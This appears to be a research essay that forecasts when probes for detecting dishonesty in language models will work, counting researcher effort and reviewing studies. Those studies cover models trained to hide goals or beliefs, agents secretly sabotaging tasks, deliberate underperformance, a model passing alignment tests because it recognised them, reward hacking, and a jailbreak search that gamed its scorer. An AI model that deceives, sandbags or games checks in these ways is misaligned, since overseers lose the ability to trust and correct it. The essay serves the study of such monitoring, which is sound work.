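The record up to 2025 is therefore a poor guide to progress on any alignment problem that can be stated exactly and has a proof that software can check. It may still help predict progress on designing a fair test of whether a model is lying, because AI systems have no comparable way to check whether they have succeeded at that.

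### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

Some comparisons use the total work a project took instead of rates. Chris Olah of Anthropic once drew a scale for the difficulty of alignment with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. It was still open in March 2026, when *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tried to put person-years on the scale.

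| Project | Person-years | Largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | Boiler inspectors, 10,000–20,000 |
| Apollo and the rocketry behind it, 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | NASA from 1958, 3.2–3.6 million |
| P versus NP, 1971–2026 | 3,000–6,000 so far | Not broken down |

The author got these figures by asking Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model, to research each project and make a Fermi estimate, which multiplies rough guesses. The model divided the two engineering projects into periods and estimated the labor in each.

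The lower estimates for the four parts of the steam engine total add up to 12,600, not 15,000. The note on boiler inspectors gives 500 to 1,500 of them over 45 years, which would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years if their number were constant. Even a straight-line rise from zero would give about 11,000 to 34,000, so either the total is too low or the note is wrong.

The decision to count inspectors matters more than these errors. Inspectors made boilers safer, but most of them presumably did no research. Without them, steam-engine safety took 2,600 to 9,500 person-years. The paper's central estimate for AI safety so far is 10,000 person-years, which is above that range but perhaps only half the total with inspectors included. If inspectors count, people who run routine safety tests on AI models should count as well.

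The Apollo estimate includes all the rocketry that led to the landings, because the author found it hard to separate safety work from the rest. About 97 percent of the labor came after NASA began in 1958. Average annual labor after that was roughly 35 times what it had been between 1945 and 1958, because of a political decision to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. A forecaster in 1955 who knew exactly how many person-years a landing required would still have got the date badly wrong by extending the trend in effort.

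The author guesses "very arbitrarily" how much of the work on P versus NP is done, and from that estimates a final total of 6,000 to 60,000 person-years. This range overlaps with the estimate for steam-engine safety and is far below the one for Apollo, although Olah's scale puts P versus NP above both. The paper concludes that beyond Apollo, the scale measures how much a problem needs a new idea that money and people can't reliably produce. Labor totals can't place a subproblem on that part of the scale, and choosing between Apollo and P versus NP requires judging whether current methods can work.

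Subproblems should also be compared with something smaller than a whole project. Early inventors' work on safety valves and pressure control took an estimated 100 to 300 person-years, similar to the guesses for work on lie detection so far. It produced a working device, but boilers kept exploding for decades.

### The projects missing from the list

Steam engines and Apollo are familiar comparisons because they succeeded. The Apollo estimate leaves out the Soviet Union's program, which also tried to land people on the Moon and never did. Including both programs in the reference class gives a success rate of one in two for this kind of effort, whereas counting only Apollo makes it look as though enough person-years guarantee a landing.

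The economic studies, like the software estimates, have a milder version of this bias. Bloom and colleagues examined many more cases than they published and kept the ones where they could match a research series to an output. A forecaster who borrows an r from these studies must separately estimate the chance that progress starts at all.

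## Probes for detecting dishonesty: effort spent and results so far

Honesty probes are a good subproblem for testing the counting methods because the work is recent, much of it is public, and researchers have published enough test results to compare with the labor spent.

### Which work counts

A workable rule is to include a study if it trains or tests probes for lying or deception, or if probe researchers could use its labeled lies. Including only papers that train a classifier on a model's activations to detect lies would leave out too much, because nobody can train or judge a probe without labeled lies, and collecting them is a large part of the work. Detectors that read only text are also hard to exclude. Cooney and colleagues, for example, ran four detectors on the same test cases, and only two were probes.

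A count of the labor spent on dishonesty probes should exclude probes for other properties. For example, one of the works that Arb Research lists under *Lie and deception detectors* detects high-stakes conversations, which need not involve lying. The count should also exclude general interpretability, although honesty probes depend on it. One of the four probe designs that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, for instance, is adapted from a method by the interpretability company Goodfire. The count will therefore understate the labor that the subproblem would require from someone starting from nothing.

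Of Arb Research's headcounts for 2025, the closest match to work on dishonesty probes is the 10–50 FTEs for lie and deception detectors. Two others are relevant, with 20–40 FTEs for extracting latent knowledge and 50–100 for monitoring concepts. The total of 80–190 means little because the first two agendas overlap and the third covers any concept that researchers can find in a model's activations, including refusal and planning as well as deception.

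The publications offer a check on that range. Arb's entry lists nine distinct works, one of them twice. Together they have 41 author credits, shared among 37 people. If each credit represents a quarter of a year of work, the nine works took about 10 person-years, the bottom of the range. The top would require more than 37 people working full time, so it can only be right if much of the labor went into unlisted work.

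### An estimate of the stock

The 2025 list has 34 author places, excluding the high-stakes probe. Six of the best-known works on truth and deception probes from 2022 to 2024 have 25, including 12 from a single Anthropic study of models with hidden triggers. At least 18 papers and research posts from 2026 fall within the boundary. Eleven of them together have 40 author places, and at the same average all 18 would have about 65. The total for all three periods is about 124.

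The formula for converting papers into person-years needs four more inputs, all of which are guesses.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of these author places that belong to the subproblem | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Share of all relevant author places that the search found | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fraction of a year's work per author place | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Share of the labor that ends up in public work | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
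| Person-years, 2022–2026 | 18 | 66 | 248 |

If the errors are independent, the low and high columns are too extreme, and the central figure could be off by a factor of about 2, giving a range of 33 to 135 person-years. The central figure includes 13 person-years up to 2024, 18 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Some of the increase in 2026 probably reflects a more thorough search for that year.

Arb's headcount of 10 to 50 FTEs, with a geometric mean of 22, gives a second estimate. Assuming work began in 2022 and had 22 FTEs in 2025, cumulative effort by the end of 2026 would be 87 person-years if effort doubled every year and 96 if it grew by 20 percent a year. The growth rate hardly matters because the field is so young. The ends of Arb's range give roughly 40 and 200 person-years.

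The geometric mean of the two estimates is a little under 80 person-years. Since both probably miss many of the same people, the range should stay wide. Reasonable low, central and high estimates are 30, 80 and 200 person-years. Assuming 30 FTEs and steady growth of 20 percent gave 180 person-years, which is near the top of the range because that calculation doesn't account for how recently the work began.

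Some labor leaves almost no trace in papers. Cadenza Labs and NDIF's *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) was a contest to build lie detectors. EleutherAI, a research group that entered, reports that 19 teams competed for a month in July. If each team had three people working half time, that would be 2.4 person-years.

The estimate also leaves out work by AI systems, which was considerable in 2026. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Lies* that Claude wrote much of their code and some of their test questions, and graded some of the answers. If people worked about 40 person-years on the subproblem in 2026 and AI made them three times as productive, the adjusted stock would be about 160 person-years rather than 80.

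### From truth probes to deception probes

The first such probes, in 2022 and 2023, were built to detect truth rather than honesty. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers to tell whether a model was reading a true statement. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do the same without labels.

These probes were fragile. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of statements from their training data. Another family of honesty classifiers mostly seemed to distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Even a perfect truth probe would not show whether a model was misleading people on purpose, because a model can state a falsehood that it takes to be true.

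Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, tried to detect the intention instead. In its 2025 study, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then made it begin the same factual statement in both cases. The probe had to identify from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens (words or word fragments) of each statement, so the probe received activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the next word, which could be "largest" or "smallest".

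This worked surprisingly well on quite different material. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on tests that included a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

When Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold, they found that the share of lies caught at a 1 percent false-positive rate was much less reliable. The released code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a whole answer by the average score of its tokens. The Apollo team had warned that thresholds were unstable and that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter how many lies the probe caught.

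### Other kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in November 2025, made the tests much broader. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. Some lies follow instructions, while others come from models that researchers trained to deceive. On most of the datasets, Apollo-style probes did little better than guessing with their threshold set to flag 1 percent of answers to ordinary requests.

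In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question when they do know it. The benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies for Llama 3.3 70B, so it usually scored the honest answers higher than the lies. Al Zami and colleagues later trained a probe in the same way at the model's middle layer and got an AUROC of 0.936. At the standard threshold, this probe still caught none of the 139 lies. The lies usually scored higher than the honest answers in the same dataset, but they all scored below the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary requests.

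The probes may have failed because there is more than one kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues tested this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (February 2026). They first trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and dishonest instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3 percent.

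They then wrote pairs of instructions for specific types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. Apollo's original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on a separate sample, reached 0.721. Picking the best deception-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

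That last figure overstates the probes' performance, because the researchers picked each probe after seeing how it scored on that dataset. Experiments on artificial data suggest that a probe matched to the type of deception often helps when that type is known in advance. A company worried about one specific kind of lie could use such a probe, but it would help less against a model that might lie in a way nobody has thought of.

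When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So detecting a familiar kind of lie is close to solved, at least in these tests, and the difficulty is getting a probe to detect kinds of lies it wasn't trained on.

Several later studies found the same gap:

- Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, retrained whole models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. Adding more types of lie to the training data did not help.
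- Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play and tested it on three other datasets in September. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.
- *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.72 for five probes on unfamiliar deception in October.

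Yoo and Skapars also found some reason for optimism. Probes trained directly on the three test datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained the information, but the role-play probe relied on the wrong features. They split the activations into 100 main directions of variation and had a language model judge which ones described something general. A probe using only the 19 highest-rated directions closed 78 percent of the gap to the best achievable result on one insider-trading test, and 25 percent on underperformance. They tried this on only one small model.

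### Lies that depend on what a model knows

Al Zami and colleagues studied what a transferable probe might be detecting. They had models play 36 characters, some deceptive and some honest, then subtracted the average activations of the honest characters from those of the deceptive ones. Finding this direction requires no labeled lies. When they added characters who pretend not to know things, the direction transferred better across Liars' Bench than ordinary probes trained on a single dataset on three of the four models, but it failed on Qwen 2.5 72B.

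The detector succeeded partly by picking up on wording. A version built only from the extra characters caught 88 percent of the false denials of knowledge but also flagged 95 percent of the true ones, because it had learned to recognize the phrase "I do not know." When the lie and the honest answer were the same sentence, the main detector had an AUROC of 0.721, and random directions scored as high as 0.733.

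The researchers then tried to detect knowledge directly. They chose 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and wrote the same denial after each. The difference in activations between the two sets gave a second detector, which scored 0.793 on the identical sentences. It also beat random directions on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. This is modest evidence that activations show whether a model knows the answer it denies knowing. But the lies and honest denials still answered different questions, so the detector could be responding to some other difference between the questions.

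Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results in October with more data and larger probes. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three-quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a true or false reply.

They tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a second task. With thresholds set so that each detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent steps, their best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a strong text monitor did. They chose the thresholds using the test data, which makes the absolute figures somewhat optimistic but affects both detectors.

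The probes also transferred to models denying a hidden goal. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for one that the researchers had trained to do badly at mathematics. These results are impressive because earlier probes had done poorly on most of the same models.

But a very simple method did about as well on this test. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The best probes beat it on the sabotage tests.

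### The trouble with labeling lies

The hardest part of labeling a lie is establishing what the model believes. Researchers usually ask a question neutrally, then ask it again under pressure, and label the second answer a lie if the model has switched to a wrong one. This method may mislabel a changed guess as a lie if the model was unsure the first time.

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples with this sort of method. When another AI model reviewed the labels with full information, about 25 percent changed. Among cases where a model had judged its own earlier statements too favorably, 46 percent changed. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

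Part of Liars' Bench uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and some of the listed answers are wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a model without the usual refusals check the answer key, and it marked 20 percent of the answers as wrong. Their own spot checks found a similar error rate. A model whose answer differs from the key may therefore be telling the truth.

Models that researchers have trained to lie may not be lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

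The researchers trained 13 better models. They trained some to treat the user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. To check that these models really believed the user was a woman, the researchers gave them tasks such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The stronger of the two base models used the trained gender 78 percent of the time on questions unlike its training data.

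On models like these, the balanced accuracy of Apollo's probe (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. A newer probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that showed up in that reasoning. This difficulty is general because proving that a model holds a hidden belief requires some way of detecting it, so the test cases tend to be lies that at least one method can already catch.

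Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly avoided the problem in their training data by using falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the transcript. If a tool reports that a test failed and the model says it passed, any careful reader can label the statement false, but hidden goals can't be labeled this way. The researchers estimate that 0.74 percent of their labels are wrong, though this estimate relies on another AI model's judgment.

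### Why misuse probes reached users first

In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported that probes were running in versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

Labels are much easier to get for this task. Cybersecurity experts can read a request and decide whether it asks for an attack, without knowing anything about the model's beliefs. The label also stays the same when Google replaces the model. Harmless examples are plentiful because nearly everything users send is harmless. The boundary is blurry, since defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, and the researchers suspect some of their labels are wrong. But experts can discuss a disputed case by looking at the text.

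With reliable labels, the team could see where the probes were failing. The simplest probe averages its score over the whole request, so a short attack inside hundreds of pages of code barely changes the result. The team selected a probe that takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest one.

| Share of requests | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier |
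|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long requests missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that an AI had disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Sending only the uncertain cases, about 8 percent of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide.

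These miss rates would be far too high for a safety argument that depended on catching every attack. Google could still use the probes because they are one defense among several, and catching most attacks with little compute is worthwhile. This use is close to the weak hope for lie detectors.

Kramár and colleagues also used an AI system, AlphaEvolve, to search for better probe designs. It wrote and tested about 2,500 probes, starting from an existing one, and closed roughly half the gap between that probe's test error and the best possible performance. In both designs the team kept, AlphaEvolve had independently found an idea similar to one of the researchers' own, which was to use the highest-scoring token instead of an average.

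People still had to do a lot of work around the search. Some of the early improvement was probably luck, because a few random starting points suited the scoring rule. In a related search for prompts that would get past the defenses, AlphaEvolve found prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the scoring program counted the crashes as successes. The same search on honesty probes would need labels good enough to withstand thousands of attempts to exploit them. With a quarter of the labels in doubt, the search could easily produce a probe that predicts the labelers' mistakes very well.

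The paper also shows that counting authors can understate the labor involved. It has seven authors, but its acknowledgments name 15 other people who worked on adding probes to Gemini, and more who contributed data and software. If honesty probes ever reach the same stage, most of the labor may be engineering by people who aren't listed as authors.

### A scale for progress

AUROC is a poor scale for forecasting, both because it has a ceiling and because a probe can score very well and still miss most lies at any threshold a company could use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of cases when it wrongly flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when wrong flags were limited to 1 percent.

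A better scale is the share of lies that a probe misses at a fixed false-alarm rate. One percent is a sensible rate because many studies already report it, but it is quite lenient. If one answer in 10,000 is a lie, a monitor that catches every lie and flags 1 percent of honest answers will raise about 100 false alarms for each lie it catches. A developer would need a second check or a much lower false-alarm rate.

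The details of the test matter as much as the rate:

- The honest answers should resemble the lies. A threshold based on ordinary chat can be far too high or too low for questions about hidden goals.
- The lies should be of a kind that was missing from the training data.
- Lies that a reader can identify from the transcript should have a separate score from those that depend on what the model believes. Progress on the first could otherwise hide a lack of progress on the second.
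- There should be at least a few thousand honest answers. With 1,000, only ten of them determine the 1 percent threshold, and the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.8 percent. In *AgentDecept*, a difference of that size tripled the number of cases caught.

Published results on this scale don't form a usable series.

| Probe and test | Basis for the 1% false-alarm rate | Lies missed |
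|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe on role-play, as reported in 2025 | Ordinary chat | 4% or less |
| The same probe after Cooney and colleagues corrected the threshold, June 2026 | Ordinary chat | 27% |
| *AgentDecept*, falsified claims by agents, October 2026 | Neutral turns | 81% |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, unfamiliar deception, October 2026 | Honest examples in the test | 92–98% |
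| Al Zami and colleagues, best detector on Llama, November 2026 | Honest answers in each dataset | 53% |
| Al Zami and colleagues, best detector on Qwen, November 2026 | Honest answers in each dataset | 97% |

The tests got harder in 2026 and the models changed too, so the much lower scores that year don't show that lie detection got worse. Researchers had good reasons to replace the tests. For example, *Rift* (2026) reports a perfect AUROC for a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested on another, such as history. But every lie came from the same request to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions, so the probe could have got a perfect score by detecting the game.

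New tests have appeared every few months since Liars' Bench, including *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026). The best way to compare results across them would be to rerun a few old methods on each new test. Researchers would have to retrain the probes, since a probe for one model doesn't work on another, but they could keep the training data and procedure the same. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) did something close to this in September, comparing eight earlier probes on models playing characters who get facts wrong.

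Even rerunning an old method can give very different results. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, one probe was retrained for a new version of the prompt and another was not. Both scored perfectly on held-out examples in which the model had followed its instructions, but on the same set of harder cases, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the other scored 0.986. A series of reruns would therefore need a fixed rule for when to retrain.

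For now, the best comparisons come from studies that tested an old and a new method side by side. On Llama, Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe trained by the older recipe missed 68 percent of the lies in Liars' Bench at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, while their best detector missed 53 percent. On Qwen, both methods missed 98 percent. The researchers had seen the benchmark's hardest dataset before designing their detector, so some of the improvement on Llama may not carry over to new lies.

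On the hidden-goal models, the median AUROC of the better probes rose from 0.75 in Cooney and colleagues' June tests to 0.91 in Hollinsworth and colleagues' October tests. Hollinsworth and colleagues added a model of their own and selected the lies somewhat differently, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Neither figure can be converted into a miss rate, but the original models and datasets are public, so somebody could calculate one for both sets of probes.

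## Forecasting when honesty probes will work

The forecast needs two targets, one for tractability and one for reaching a standard.

For the first, suppose someone writes a new set of lies every year, of kinds missing from the training data, and tests that year's best public method and the previous year's on it. Probes reach the target when the newer method misses at least a fifth fewer lies at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, two years in a row and on two unrelated models.

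Honesty probes don't clearly work yet. Al Zami and colleagues' best detector missed 53 percent of lies on Llama, just over a fifth fewer than the 68 percent an older method missed, but it did hardly any better than that method on Qwen.

The second target requires a probe on a frontier model released in the past six months to miss at most 5 percent of unfamiliar lies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of similar honest answers. The forecast starts from the 53 percent miss rate on Llama. This starting point is optimistic, because Llama is an older open model and the best detector on Qwen missed 97 percent.

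### The dates

The central estimate is 80 person-years of effort by the end of 2026, about 40 of them in 2026. The forecast assumes that this annual effort then grows by 21 percent a year, McAleese's rate for technical safety research.

The threshold model suits the first target because what's missing may be an idea. The table uses α values of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the last is close to the rough figure for mathematical conjectures. The returns model suits the second target because misses should fall gradually once researchers have an approach that works. If the parallel-work exponent λ is 1 and performance is one divided by the miss rate, performance is proportional to the stock of effort raised to the power r. Cutting the miss rate from 53 to 5 percent is a 10.6-fold improvement, which requires about 5 times the present stock of effort if r is 1.5, 10.6 times if r is 1, and 2,600 times if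 r is 0.3.

If every year's estimate were off by the same factor, the errors would cancel out, so the low and high cases below also differ in the share of the work that is recent. The low case assumes 30 person-years, 25 of them in 2026, and the high case assumes 200, 40 of them in 2026.

| Effort so far | First target, α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 | Second target, r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
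| Low (30) | 2028 | 2029 | 2034 | 2030 | 2033 | 2060 |
| Central (80) | 2028 | 2031 | 2037 | 2031 | 2035 | 2063 |
| High (200) | 2030 | 2034 | 2041 | 2035 | 2039 | 2068 |

The dates for the first target mark when the chance of success reaches 50 percent. The dates for the second target assume that probes are already tractable. If the miss rate stays at 53 percent until 2031 and then starts to fall, the central date with r at 1 moves from 2035 to 2041.

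The absolute count matters more to a funder than to a forecaster. Cotton-Barratt shows that in the threshold model, the next unit of effort has an α/z chance of solving the problem, where z is the effort so far. With α at 0.5, another person-year has a 1.7 percent chance of success if 30 person-years have already gone into the problem, but only a 0.25 percent chance if 200 have.

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the central stock, an α of 0.5 and an r of 1.

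| Change | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2031 | 2035 |
| α of 1 or 0.25 | 2028 or 2037 | no effect |
| r of 1.5 or 0.3 | no effect | 2031 or 2063 |
| Effort grows by 50 percent a year, or not at all | 2030 or 2033 | 2032 or 2046 |
| Low or high estimate of past effort | 2029 or 2034 | 2033 or 2039 |
| AI multiplies labor by 10 from the start of 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Standard of 10 or 1 percent misses | no effect | 2032 or 2042 |
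| Probes start from 97 percent misses | no effect | 2037 |
| Performance is the odds of catching a lie | no effect | 2038 |

Varying r moves the second date by 32 years, far more than any other input. For the first target, varying α moves the date by nine years, and varying the effort estimate moves it by five. AI labor could matter a great deal, but this calculation is generous because it assumes that ten times the labor makes research ten times as fast.

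The field's own results provide a rough check on r. Suppose the older recipe on Llama represents the state of the art at the end of 2025. On that assumption, misses fell from 68 to 53 percent during 2026, while the stock implied by the paper count rose from 31 to 66 person-years. This gives an r of only about 0.33 and a forecast date of 2059. Even with ten times as much labor from 2027 onward, the date would be 2047.

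Those results can also support a much earlier date. A useless probe that flags 1 percent of everything still misses 99 percent of lies, so one divided by the miss rate starts at about 1 and hardly changes at first. The odds of catching a lie (lies caught divided by lies missed) start near zero, which fits the formula better. Using those odds gives an r of 0.84 and a date of 2041. An arbitrary choice of performance measure therefore moves the date by 18 years, with the same labor and test results.

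A single comparison on one model is too little evidence to take 2041 or 2059 literally, but it does make 2035 look optimistic. A reasonable forecast is an even chance of reaching the first target by about 2031 and perhaps a one-in-five chance of reaching the second by the end of 2035. If the second target is reached by then, it will probably be because somebody found a better approach than the ones behind the 2026 results.

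### New models and missing labels

These calculations assume that lies stay equally hard to detect while researchers learn to detect them. But AI developers replace their models every few months, and a test that worked on the old model can fail on the new one.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. According to Nanda and colleagues, the tests had been measuring awareness of evaluation. Anyone extrapolating from the original scores would have concluded that the problem was solved.

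Newer models also write down less of their thinking. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This increases the need for probes, which don't rely on what a model writes. It also makes probes harder to build and test, because researchers often read a model's reasoning to confirm that it lied.

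A small amount of this drift can delay the second target by years. Suppose each year's new models raise the miss rate of an unchanged method by 10 percent, so that a 20 percent miss rate becomes 22 percent after one year. With r at 1 and the central estimates, the date moves from 2035 to 2042. If the yearly increase is 21 percent, matching the growth in effort, probes never reach the standard. Nobody has measured this rate, but researchers could do so by rerunning old methods on new models.

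Apollo Research, the group behind the best-known deception probe, has changed its plans for a similar reason. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it now mainly studies whether and how scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate) will arise as training changes. Tests of scheming are its second priority because they can't show what the next generation of models will do.

The lack of labels is a worse problem for the forecast, because without them nobody could tell whether probes had reached the standard. In Cotton-Barratt's model, failure is informative only if people would recognize success, and when a capable AI hides a goal nobody gave it, there may be no one who knows the correct label.

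Wrong labels also limit measured performance. If a fifth of the answers labeled as lies in a test are honest, a perfect detector will appear to miss 20 percent of the lies. Better probes alone could not then reduce the measured miss rate to 5 percent.

Some recent work suggests ways around this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Neither model needs labeled lies. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported the finding. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a model's individual neurons as detectors,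 which also requires no labels. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Probes may also do better on the related problem of reward hacking, in which a model games the score on a task instead of doing what people wanted. The evidence is easier to see there, because a reader can often identify reward hacking from a transcript, for example when a model copies a solution from memory after being told to work it out. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) finds the underlying signal using simple synthetic code examples and reports that its probes generalize well beyond their training data. This result is encouraging for the first target, but it doesn't provide labels for hidden beliefs.

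If any of these methods solves honesty monitoring, the count of 80 person-years will have covered the wrong work. The forecast would then be right about probes but too pessimistic about honesty monitoring.

### Forecasts that don't use labor

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei stated a goal for Anthropic that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he described interpretability as being in a race with it.

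Anthropic seems unlikely to meet the goal, though it isn't overdue if "by 2027" includes all of that year. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was a growing need to investigate misbehavior that had already happened, including cyberattacks on real people and systems.

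This doesn't mean the team has given up on detection, since Lindsey describes monitoring activations as more urgent than before. Such monitoring is also closer to Amodei's goal than a complete account of a model's circuits would be. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change in 2025, from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. A headcount would show little change at either company, although the labor going into particular subproblems changed a lot.

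Amodei has changed his approach to the race, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he argues for legislation to slow the most advanced AI development enough to get through the current period safely. The extra time would help probes only if researchers kept working on them at the same rate and if fewer new models meant less drift.

His 5-to-10-year bet looks better than the 2027 goal, and it overlaps with the central dates of 2031 and 2035 in the worked forecast. The overlap only weakly supports the bet or the forecast, because his target covers many kinds of problem besides lying and he would presumably accept methods other than probes.

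OpenAI set a more ambitious deadline in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team that would try to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. OpenAI said that success wasn't guaranteed, and that a solution would require evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community.

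The deadline is July 2027, but OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, as Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* (2024) reported. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to the promised computing power. One said nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year.

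Superintelligence alignment may have been far too hard to solve in four years, but this episode provides almost no evidence either way. The forecast failed at its fifth step because the projected effort did not appear, before the difficulty of the problem had much chance to matter.

Anthropic completed a much smaller goal early. In February 2026, it set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways to trick a model past its safeguards), in this case safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method was meant to match all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a target date of January 1, 2027, with "moderate confidence," and a completion date of October 6, 2026.

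The goal was less than a year away, the company already had a technical path in mind, and there was a specific group of people to compare the system with. None of this is true of honesty probes on unfamiliar lies. This is also only one success, which the company graded itself, and "moderate confidence" is too vague to score. Anthropic has also begun an annual self-assessment. The first heading in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". Comparing several editions might eventually show how well the company judges its own progress.

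Individual researchers have also publicly changed their minds. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a program director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, assuming alignment research made no further progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic both replied that the hardest part, overseeing systems smarter than people, is still to come.

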